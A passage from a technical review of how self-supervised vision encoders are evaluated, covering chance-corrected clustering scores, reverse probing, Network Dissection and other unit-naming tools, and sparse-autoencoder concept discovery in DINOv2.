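Here U and V are two ways of dividing the same images into groups. A serious weakness of NMI is that it can be well above zero even when the encoder hasn't grouped any images together. For example, suppose four images are striped, four are plain, and the encoder puts each image in its own cluster. Knowing the cluster identifies the image and therefore its label, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. The entropies are 1 bit for the labels and 3 bits for the clusters, so NMI is 1/2.

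Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the amount expected by chance:

AMI(U, V) = (I(U; V) − E) / (mean(H(U), H(V)) − E)

E is the average mutual information after randomly reassigning the images to groups of the same sizes. In the example, any reassignment also gives 1 bit, so AMI is (1 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0. An AMI of 1 means perfect agreement, and the score can be slightly below 0.

In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) also object to the denominator, which changes from one candidate to the next because it includes the entropy of the clusters being judged. If one encoder puts striped and plain images in two pure clusters and another puts them in four pure clusters of equal size, both give the full 1 bit about stripes, but their NMIs are 1 and 0.67. Jerdee and colleagues would divide by the entropy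 of the true labels alone, which gives 1 for both, and correct differently for the number of groups.

The right denominator depends on the question. To find what share of the labels the clusters explain, the evaluator divides by the entropy of the labels. Reverse probing measures what share of the clustering the labels explain, so the natural denominator is the entropy of the clusters. The encoder with four stripe clusters would then score only 0.5, because the label "striped" doesn't determine which of the two striped clusters an image belongs to.

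Laina and colleagues report NMI and AMI between the cluster the probe rates most likely and the actual one. These scores aren't quite the quantity they derive, because they ignore the probe's confidence. But each prediction is computed from the labels, so the predictions can't have more mutual information with the clusters than the labels do.

### How the encoders of 2022 compared

This comparison uses encoders that are now old, but it is still the main test of reverse probing. The linear accuracies are ImageNet scores, in per cent, from the encoders' own papers. NMI and AMI are multiplied by 100.

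| Encoder | Network | Linear accuracy | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, 200 epochs | ResNet-50 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 56.1 |
| PCL-v2 | ResNet-50 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 62.1 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| Trained with labels | ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 | 78.8 |
| MoCo-v3 | ViT-B/16 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 73.7 |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
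| Trained with labels | ViT-B/16 | – | 94.4 | 93.1 |

Laina and colleagues found a strong overall correlation between linear accuracy and the reverse probe's accuracy, but the encoders ranked differently on the two measures. PCL-v2 and MoCo-v2 are almost level on linear accuracy but 4.1 points apart on NMI. MoCo-v3 on a ResNet-50 is slightly behind DINO on linear accuracy but 2.8 points ahead on NMI. The scores varied by only about 0.1 between clusterings, so the randomness of k-means doesn't explain these gaps. But each entry comes from only one trained network, and another training run could give a different result.

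Longer training sometimes improved linear accuracy but not NMI. Between 200 and 800 epochs, SwAV's linear accuracy rose from 73.9% to 75.3%, while its NMI fell from 69.2 to 68.8. MoCo-v2 improved on both measures, with its NMI rising from 64.8 to 69.0.

The vision transformers scored much higher than the ResNets, by more than their linear accuracies would suggest. Among the transformers, DINO scored higher than MoCo-v3, but Laina and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair because DINO trained for 800 epochs and MoCo-v3 for 300. The networks trained with labels scored highest of all, which is unsurprising because the vocabulary includes the labels they learned to predict.

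Comparing NMI with AMI shows how much of the NMI score is due to chance. If Laina and colleagues used the standard formulas, MoCo-v3's NMI of 71.5 and AMI of 64.5 imply that randomly shuffled predictions would still have an NMI of about 20. AMI is therefore the better measure of absolute quality, though both metrics rank most of these encoders in the same order.

### What each group of concepts adds

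To find out which concepts matter, Laina and colleagues trained a probe on ImageNet's labels alone, then added one group of expert labels at a time. The table shows the change in NMI for four ResNet-50 encoders. OBoW, which was not in the comparison above, learns to predict which of a set of "visual words" occur in an image.

| Encoder | ImageNet labels alone | + objects | + scenes | + materials | + textures | + other |
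|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| SwAV | 61.9 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| OBoW | 64.7 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Scenes and materials add about as much as extra object labels for the older encoders, but they add much less for MoCo-v3. Laina and colleagues conclude that MoCo-v3's representation shares very little information with concepts other than the ImageNet classes.

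That conclusion goes too far, because each gain measures only what a group adds once the ImageNet class is known. The label "zebra" already implies stripes, so a texture label would add almost nothing even if the encoder represented stripes perfectly. The negative gains also show that the estimates are imprecise. Extra labels can't reduce the true mutual information, so a drop of 0.4 must come from imperfect training, overfitting or the use of hard predictions. MoCo-v3's gains of 0.2 and 0.3 are smaller than this error.

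The sum of the separate gains also differs from the joint gain. For MoCo-v1, the separate gains sum to 9.8 points, but all the groups together raise NMI by 8.2, presumably because the groups overlap. For MoCo-v3, the separate gains sum to 1.3 points, while the joint gain is 3.8. Some of MoCo-v3's clusters may depend on combinations of concepts from different groups, though differences in how well the probes trained could also explain the larger joint gain.

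The probe's weights help in examining individual clusters. Laina and colleagues looked for pairs of clusters that the probe often confused when it had only ImageNet labels, but could distinguish after they added a group of concepts. They then compared the two clusters' weights to see which labels separated them. Two clusters of hockey pucks differed in whether people were present, and scene labels separated flying birds from perched ones. Textures distinguished peacocks with open tails from those with closed tails. These examples were selected, so they show the kinds of distinction an encoder can make, but not how common such distinctions are.

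### How much depends on the ImageNet labels

The ImageNet labels have three advantages over the rest of the vocabulary. People assigned them, while the other labels contain the experts' errors. There are 1,000 of them, the same as the number of clusters, and the images were collected to illustrate them.

It is hard to say how much of a score the expert labels account for, because they overlap so much with ImageNet's labels. OBoW's NMI is 64.7 with ImageNet's labels alone, 64.8 with the expert labels alone, and 71.5 with both. The expert labels therefore seem to contribute either 64.8 points or 6.8, depending on whether they are added before or after ImageNet's.

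Laina and colleagues also clustered the photographs in Places-365, using its scene labels instead of ImageNet's labels. With 500 clusters, DeepCluster-v2 had an NMI of 58.1, SwAV 57.3, SeLa-v2 57.0 and MoCo-v2 54.4. DeepCluster-v2 also scored the highest of the four on ImageNet, but SeLa-v2 scored higher than SwAV there. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend entirely on ImageNet's classes, but it covers only four encoders, three of which learned by clustering.

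Laina and colleagues ran a stricter test on ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of object photographs. They kept the clusters and probes from ImageNet, left out ImageNet's labels, and tried to predict which cluster each new image would fall into. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 20.6% for SeLa-v2 and from 46.9% to 12.2% for OBoW, which dropped from third of six encoders to last. The cause is unclear. The experts may make more mistakes on unusual photographs, or images with the same concepts may land in different clusters.

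### How much depends on k-means

Even with a perfect vocabulary, the score depends on how the evaluator divides the vectors into groups. Laina and colleagues showed this with SCAN, a method that refines a MoCo encoder and learns its own way of assigning images to 1,000 clusters. The reverse probe predicted the right cluster 54.2% of the time when they ran k-means on SCAN's vectors, and 62.1% of the time when they used SCAN's own assignments. For SeLa-v1, k-means gave the higher score, 33.1% compared with 29.2% for its own assignments.

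They also considered whether k-means favours encoders that learned by clustering, which tended to score higher than others with similar linear accuracy. They answer that the two highest-ranked ResNet-50s, MoCo-v3 and OBoW, learned in other ways, and that most of the clustering methods use different algorithms and numbers of clusters. MoCo-v3 is a good counterexample, but OBoW is a weaker one because they elsewhere list it among the methods that use a clustering mechanism.

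Many self-supervised methods train the encoder with a small extra network on top, called a projector, which they discard afterwards. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (Weng, An et al., 2025) compares the encoder's output with the projector's first hidden layer, which is only one linear layer away. Linear classifiers did almost equally well on both, but the encoder's output formed more compact clusters that matched the true classes better. A reverse probe could therefore give quite different scores to two sets of vectors that score almost the same on a linear probe.

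That sensitivity is useful for searching or sorting images by similarity, but it is a drawback when testing only whether a concept is available to a classifier.

### Scoring clusters directly against labels

If every image has exactly one label, the evaluator can calculate AMI without a probe, using a table of how many images of each class fall in each cluster. This doesn't work for the full concept vocabulary, because the table would need a row for every combination of labels. Each set of labels therefore needs its own score.

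Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest study of this kind, *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. They scored encoders on 26 datasets with six clustering procedures. For most trained encoders, they first compressed the vectors with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. This gave better clusters than the original vectors. All the encoders were trained only on ImageNet. The study excluded DINOv2 because its training images overlap with all the commonly used test datasets.

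The table shows AMI × 100 for encoders with the same medium-sized vision transformer, averaged over the clustering procedures:

| Dataset | Trained with labels | DINO | MoCo-v3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75 | 64 | 57 | 23 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 39 | 40 | 37 | 22 |
| Stanford Cars | 24 | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| Flowers | 67 | 88 | 78 | 54 |
| DTD (textures) | 45 | 58 | 55 | 37 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

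On ImageNet and similar photographs, clusters from self-supervised encoders matched the labels less well than clusters from encoders trained with labels. On datasets far from ImageNet, such as textures and satellite images, the self-supervised encoders scored 4.1 points higher on average, excluding MAE. Fine-tuning the self-supervised encoders on ImageNet's labels raised their scores on ImageNet-like data by 11.1 points and lowered them on the distant datasets by 5.8.

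These results partly support the reverse-probing ranking. On a ResNet-50, MoCo-v3 scores 47 on ImageNet and DINO scores 44. This ranking matches the reverse probe's and is the opposite of the linear probe's. But DINO scores slightly higher on scenes (34 against 32) and textures (51 against 49), so MoCo-v3's lead may be specific to images and labels like ImageNet's.

The texture scores also help interpret the small texture gains in reverse probing. MoCo-v3's clusters follow textures moderately well when the images are close-ups of textures. But in photographs of objects, differences between the objects probably dominate the distances between representations, so textures have little influence on the clusters. Whether an encoder groups images by texture therefore depends on what else varies in the test set.

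A low score may also mean that the clusters follow some property other than the labels. Lowe and colleagues inspected the SVHN clusters and found that they seemed to correspond to the colour and font of the digits rather than to which digit was shown. A reverse probe could have tested this if the images had been labelled by colour and font.

Backgrounds affect the clusters too. Lowe and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class, then onto random backgrounds. The AMI fell from 65 to 44 for MoCo-v3's vision transformer, from 73 to 61 for DINO, and from 66 to 51 for the network trained with labels. So some of MoCo-v3's apparent grouping by object also depends on the background.

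Raw pixels are a useful baseline, particularly for simple images. Their clusters scored 54 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 74 for DINO, but only 2 on ImageNet and 5 on textures. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) uses untrained networks as another baseline when it compares clusters with people's broad categories of objects.

### Clusters from DINOv2 and DINOv3

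No published study seems to have applied reverse probing to DINOv2 or DINOv3. The closest evidence comes from studies that score these models' clusters directly.

Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026), in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, clustered wildlife-camera photographs of 60 mammal and bird species, with 200 images per species. An automatic detector had cropped each image around the animal, which removed most of the background. They compressed DINOv3's vectors to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself and can leave out images that fit in none of them. The clusters reached a V-measure of 0.943, with 1.14% of the images left out. Standard V-measure equals NMI with the mean of the entropies as denominator, so it isn't corrected for chance, but the correction would be small with so many images per species.

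Lowe and colleagues had a much less encouraging result for species on iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 species of plants and animals. They measured the share of the labels' entropy that the clusters explained, after correcting for chance. This share was high for broad groups such as kingdoms, but no more than 10% for species. Markoff and colleagues had far fewer species, more images of each and cropped photographs, so the contrast can't be attributed to better encoders. They also used the species labels to compare thousands of combinations of encoders and clustering methods, so their best score is probably somewhat optimistic.

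When Markoff and colleagues deliberately made more clusters than there were species, some of the extra clusters separated animals by age, sex or coat. Under a score based on species labels, these divisions count as errors, even though people can name them. If a reverse probe included labels for age and sex, divisions by those traits would raise the encoder's score.

Clusters of image patches can also reflect position in the frame, which concept vocabularies rarely include. Yu and colleagues measured this as the mutual information between a patch's cluster and its position, divided by the entropy of the clusters. True object and background labels also depend on position, because sky, for example, is usually at the top. But clusters of the "key" vectors from the attention layers of MAE, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 depended on position more than those labels did. In a reverse probe on patches, this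 extra dependence would appear as unexplained variation unless the evaluator added position to the labels.

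## Matching single units to named concepts

Linear probes and reverse probes can work even when a concept is spread over the whole vector. A more demanding test is whether single units represent concepts. If they do, a user can see which concepts an encoder represents in an image by looking at its most active units.

Bau and colleagues proposed the best-known test, Network Dissection, in 2017. They designed it for convolutional networks, where each unit is a channel of a layer. For every image, a channel produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position.

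### How Network Dissection works

The evaluator runs the Broden images through the network and does the following for each unit:

1. Find the value T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counting every position in every image.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image's labels, and mark the pixels where it reaches T.
3. Compare the marked pixels with each concept's labelled pixels. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Both counts run over all images that have labels for that category of concept.
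4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU. The unit counts as a detector if this IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's score is its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts that have a detector. Ten dog detectors therefore add only one to the score.

For example, suppose the set has ten images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 100,000 pixels in total. The threshold then marks about 500 pixels, with 200 on lamps and 300 on walls. Across the whole set, lamps cover 800 pixels and walls cover 30,000.

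IoU with "lamp" = 200 / (500 + 800 − 200) = 0.18

IoU with "wall" = 300 / (500 + 30,000 − 300) = 0.01

The unit counts as a lamp detector, even though more of its marked pixels are on walls. It could not have counted as a wall detector, because its IoU with walls would be only 0.017 even if all 500 of its marked pixels were on walls. A unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels cannot reach the cut-off for any concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels.

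The threshold favours small, specific concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, varied the share of marked positions from 0.25% to 4%. With larger shares, more units got general names such as colours and textures. For example, a unit that responded to horses and one that responded to paintings both matched "brown" best.

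The 0.04 cut-off is lenient. If a concept covers as many pixels as the unit marks, only about 8% of the marked pixels have to fall on the concept, though this is about 15 times what random placement would give. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Wider layers also tend to score higher. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, many more unique detectors appeared, while accuracy changed by only about half a point. An evaluator who compares a layer of 2,048 units with one of 768 should at least also report the score as a share of the units.

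### Rotating the representation

Earlier researchers had found that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If that were true in general, there would be little point in naming units, because any direction in the space would be equally meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes.

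They drew a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix Q and replaced each vector f(x) with Qf(x), so each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Partial rotations gave intermediate counts, which fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both.

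The rotation can't reduce what the network can do. If the original network computes g(f(x)), then computing g(Qᵀr) from the rotated vector r = Qf(x) gives the same outputs, because Qᵀ undoes Q. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated vectors. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places-365 and retrained its top layers from scratch, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original vectors and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

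This is direct evidence that the interpretability of units can change while accuracy stays the same, because the rotation preserves all the information. Rotation also leaves linear probes and distances unaffected, so two encoders can have the same linear-probe accuracy, nearest neighbours and k-means clusters but differ fivefold in their number of unique detectors.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Bau and colleagues trained one AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, and one without. The normalised network had significantly fewer detectors, although its accuracy was similar (50.5%, against 50.0% for the other). They suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

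Networks with more object detectors may still tend to be more accurate. Bau and colleagues found a positive correlation across their networks between the number of object detectors and accuracy at recognising human actions. However, the networks trained with labels and those trained without formed two separate clusters, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between the two groups.

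The rotated networks had all learned from labels, and units in a self-supervised encoder may not align as closely with concepts. MoCo's loss, for instance, depends only on dot products such as q·k, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together, so the loss doesn't favor aligning concepts with the coordinates of those vectors. Any alignment would have to come from elsewhere, such as the non-linear functions that act on each unit separately inside the network. An evaluator can check for alignment by dissecting the encoder before and after a random rotation of its representation. If the number of detectors barely changes, the original units match concepts about as well as random directions do.

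### Self-supervised networks in 2017

Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 self-supervised networks, nearly all of them AlexNets. The networks' training tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, and colouring grey photographs. These methods all predate contrastive learning with MoCo, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

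The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, while an AlexNet trained on Places-365 labels had the most unique detectors overall. However, the sound-prediction and jigsaw networks had a few detectors for objects and parts, perhaps because people and cars make recognisable sounds and solving a jigsaw depends on how parts fit together.

The colouring network had almost no colour detectors. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that units come to represent the concepts a network's task requires. But this network had to predict colours, so one could argue that its task required colour concepts more than any other task did. A simpler explanation is that it trained on grey images and so never had any colour to detect.

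### UniMoCo and the two ways of counting

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) extended MoCo-v2 in *UniMoCo* so that it could also learn from labels, by treating images with the same label as matches. They trained ResNet-50s with labels for 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the ImageNet images, and compared them with MoCo-v2, which uses no labels, and with a standard supervised ImageNet classifier.

Linear-probe accuracy rose steadily with the share of labels, from 71.1% to 76.4%. The total number of detectors, which counts every named unit, also rose, but the number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest for the network with 10% of the labels. Although MoCo-v2's linear-probe accuracy was 5.4 points lower than the ordinary classifier's, it had more detectors in total, so learning without labels no longer seemed to imply fewer nameable units.

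The total number of detectors and the number of unique detectors differ because many units can share a name. If the total rises while the unique count stays about the same, most of the additional detectors must be for concepts that already had one. This can happen on a large scale. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) names units with a text model, groups the names into categories, and reports 146 dog units but only 31 bird units in the last layer of one network.

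Another explanation from Dai and colleagues is that a unit may detect several concepts, while the procedure counts only the best match. They suggest that the total number of detectors may be a good indicator of how well a network transfers to other tasks, because it rose along with their object-detection scores. This is weak evidence, since both could depend on the share of labels. The match was also imperfect, because the network with all the labels had the most detectors but scored slightly lower on COCO than the one with 60% after the shorter of two fine-tuning schedules (39.6 against 39.8).

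The number of unique detectors is the better measure of how much of a vocabulary the units cover. The total number of detectors is better for estimating how many units match a named concept.

### What one name per unit leaves out

A network can represent a concept well without devoting a unit to it. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single unit for each Broden concept with a weighted combination of all the units in the layer. For marking pixels, the combination first applies each unit's threshold:

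prediction = σ(Σ wₖ · [unit k is above its threshold])

Here [ ] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. They learned the weights w on training images and tested both versions on other images. To classify whole images, they combined the units' average activations instead.

In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 88% of concepts in classification and 76% in segmentation. Most of the exceptions in classification had very few training images. For most categories of concept, accuracy improved until the combination included about 50 units, but for scenes it stopped improving at about 15.

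Fong and Vedaldi also tested five of the self-supervised AlexNets. Combining units improved their scores by a factor of five to six, compared with two to four for networks trained with labels. This suggests that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units. If so, the small number of object detectors in 2017 partly reflects how the networks stored objects rather than how much they had learned about them.

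The comparison has two weaknesses, however. A ratio can be large just because the single units did badly. An increase in IoU from 0.01 to 0.06 is sixfold and one from 0.05 to 0.15 is only threefold, yet the second network is much better at finding the concept. The combination is also a linear probe, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from what the probe itself learned.

A unit can also respond to several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi show one that seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Network Dissection labels such a unit with only the best-fitting concept, which hides the others. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of the units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts, while many units in the other layers were not the best match for any. The first layer has far fewer units than there are concepts, so some of its units must be the best match for more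 than one.

Even a correct name may describe only a unit's strongest responses. The best single unit for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many images that contained dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold. The usual display of the images that activate a unit most doesn't reveal these failures.

The method misses concepts that aren't in Broden, and Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would also score poorly, because each leg is only a small part of the area labelled "chair". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that about half of the names can change when the evaluator uses a different set of images.

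One response is to search for better directions instead of treating the coordinates as special. For example, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find 32,000 directions in DINOv2.

### Naming units without pixel labels

Labelling pixels takes a lot of work. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes a 2020 version of Network Dissection that gets the labels from a segmentation model, but someone still has to label pixels to train that model. Other tools need no pixel labels, and they can also name units that give one number per image instead of a map, such as the coordinates of a vision transformer's class token.

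*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which needs only whole-image labels. INVERT ranks images by a unit's response, calculates the AUC of that ranking for each concept, and names the unit after the concept with the highest AUC. It can also combine labels with logical operators such as "and" and "or". On units whose true concept is known, INVERT was at least as accurate as Network Dissection in every test.

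Oikarinen and Weng went further in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which needs no labelled images. The evaluator supplies any set of images and a separate list of words. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the product of an image's vector and a word's vector measures how well they match. The tool then looks for the word that best fits the images to which the unit responds most strongly. Its score is roughly:

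log(how well the word fits the unit's top images) − λ · log(how common the word is overall)

The second term, with weight λ, stops the tool from choosing words that fit almost any photograph.

This makes it practical to name every unit in a modern encoder. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and a vision transformer trained with labels. Each model had 12 layers of 768 units, and the names came from a list of the 20,000 most common English words. The paper kept only the units that scored above their layer's average, a little over 300 per layer.

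In all four networks, colours were the most common names in the first layer. Textures and materials appeared mainly in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The early layers had fewer than 100 different names and the late ones about twice as many. The network trained with labels tended to have the most names and MAE the fewest. Almost half of MAE's named units in the middle layers were for textures or materials, which resembles the 2017 result. By contrast, a very high share of DINOv2's named units in the late layers were for animals, plants and other natural things, as in the network trained with labels.

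We can't tell from these results which encoder has the most nameable units, because keeping only the units above their layer's average gives every network a similar number. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this and say that DINOv2 would have had more concepts under a fixed cut-off. The differences between DINOv2 and MAE may come from their training images rather than their training methods.

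### Checking the names

CLIP-Dissect always finds a best word for a unit, even if none of them fits. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed an automatic check. An image generator makes pictures of the proposed name, and the evaluator compares the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs of many things. CoSy reports two scores:

AUC = share of pairs in which the generated picture gets a stronger response than the photograph

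MAD = (mean response to generated pictures − mean response to photographs) / standard deviation for photographs

Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on the output units of four ImageNet classifiers, where each unit's correct name is its class. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98–0.99 and random names 0.44–0.49, so CoSy can at least detect a completely wrong name.

The table gives the average AUC for units in late layers. MILAN writes free-form descriptions of the images that most activate a unit. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a name for the unit, generates pictures of the named concept, and measures the unit's response. It then uses the result to propose a better name, usually repeating the process for ten rounds.

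| Encoder | Tested by | MILAN | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | Kopf and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.95 | – |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | Kopf and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.78 | – |
| DINO, ViT-S/8 | Kopf and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.95 | – |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | Zaigrajew and colleagues | – | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
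| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | Zaigrajew and colleagues | – | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B/16 | Zaigrajew and colleagues | – | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Self-supervised transformers do about as well here as networks trained with labels. CLIP-Dissect's names score 0.95 on both DINO and the ResNet-50, and DINOv3 scores close to the label-trained transformer with all three tools. Scores from the two studies are only roughly comparable, since they differ by up to 0.10 for the same tool and type of network.

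A unit may score low because it was given a poor name, even if it responds to a nameable concept. On DINOv3, LINE scores 0.94 and the older tools score 0.76, so many of DINOv3's units respond to nameable concepts that the older tools missed. Across all the networks, about a quarter of LINE's final names came from the language model rather than from its starting list of ImageNet classes. For one unit, LINE started with "pool table" from that list and ended with "weightlifting".

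LINE has an advantage in this test because it chooses names by how the unit responds to pictures from the same image generator that CoSy uses. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the other tools. They also note that neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks that other researchers have since proposed.

A high AUC also doesn't show that a name has the right level of generality. For example, a unit that responds equally strongly to all birds would respond more to pictures of hens than to nearly all the ordinary photographs, so "hen" would score close to 1. A fairer test of "hen" would include plenty of other birds among the photographs.

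The check is probably least reliable for colours and textures. Kopf and colleagues found that image generators do poorly with abstract descriptions such as "white objects", which may partly explain MILAN's low scores. In a ResNet-18, all the tools they tested scored lower in the early layers, where colour and texture concepts are most common. The lower scores may be due to worse names or worse generated pictures.

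Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test without generated images. It correlates a unit's response to each image in a dataset with SigLIP's score for how well the image matches the unit's name. On DINOv3, the average correlation was 0.032 for LINE, 0.024 for INVERT and 0.009 for CLIP-Dissect. A name can be correct and still have a correlation this low, even alongside an AUC of 0.94, if its concept is rare. For example, if a concept appears in one image in a thousand and the unit's response to it is two standard deviations above normal, the correlation is only about 0.06, because the name explains almost none of the unit's variation over the other images.

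## Finding concept directions with sparse autoencoders and checking them

A linear probe finds a direction only for a concept that someone has labelled, and Network Dissection tests only the network's own coordinates. A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Some of these directions correspond to concepts people can name, but training doesn't guarantee this, so the evaluator has to check.

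### Why units mix concepts

The base DINOv2 model describes each patch with 768 numbers, but photographs contain far more than 768 kinds of nameable thing. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts by giving each one its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works if only a few concepts are present at a time.

For example, two units can represent three concepts with directions 120° apart: "striped" along (1, 0), "wooden" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "furry" along (−0.5, −0.87). To test for a concept, we take the dot product of the image's vector with the concept's direction and set negative results to 0.

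| Concepts in the image | Vector | Striped | Wooden | Furry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped and wooden | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test works for one concept, gives a weaker signal for two, and fails for three because they cancel out. The first unit is high for stripes and low for wood and fur, while the second is high for wood and low for fur, so neither has a simple name.

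The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues, starts from the "linear representation hypothesis", which holds that each vector is a sum of a few directions from a set of nearly perpendicular ones, and that this set is much larger than the number of coordinates. If this is true, finding the concepts means finding this set.

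### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two layers. For a vector x from the frozen encoder, they compute:

z = σ(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W₂ is that latent's direction. In the simplest version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term makes the reconstruction x̂ resemble x. The second penalizes activations, so most latents stay at 0 for any given image. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

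Newer versions control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps the K largest activations for each vector and sets the rest to 0. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so complicated images can use more latents than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first group of latents has to reconstruct x by itself, then the first two groups together, and so on, and training minimizes the sum of the errors. This encourages the first latents to learn general concepts and later ones to learn details.

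The evaluator also chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested sizes from 1 to 64 times the length of the vector.

The autoencoder never reproduces the vectors perfectly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2, each with 6,144 latents and 64 active at a time. The reconstructions missed 11% of the variance for CLIP and 20% for DINOv2. A concept that lies mostly in the missing part will not show up in the latents.

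A good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%. They found almost only the most common ones.

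This test may be harder than real use because it puts 20 active directions in 100 coordinates, whereas Fel and colleagues allow an average of eight in 768. Its results are still a good reason to expect autoencoders to miss rare concepts.

### What classification, segmentation and depth estimation use in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2's vectors for 1.4 million ImageNet images. Each image gives 261 vectors: 256 for patches, one for the class token, and four for registers, which are extra tokens that don't belong to any patch. The reconstruction explained more than 88% of the variance.

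They then asked which latents matter for three tasks. Suppose a linear classifier gives a class the score w·x. Since x is approximately the sum of zⱼdⱼ, where zⱼ is the activation of latent j and dⱼ is its direction, the score is approximately the sum of zⱼ(w·dⱼ). A latent's importance is therefore its average activation multiplied by w·dⱼ.

Classification used the widest range of latents, probably in part because an ImageNet classifier has so many outputs. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the three most important latents included one that Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. It fires on patches around the animal but not on the animal, and it stops firing if they mask the animal. Someone who saw only where it fires might wrongly conclude that DINOv2 recognises rabbits by the grass.

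For segmentation, the 50 most important latents all fired along the outlines of objects, such as ears, limbs and towers. Their directions were also unusually similar to each other.

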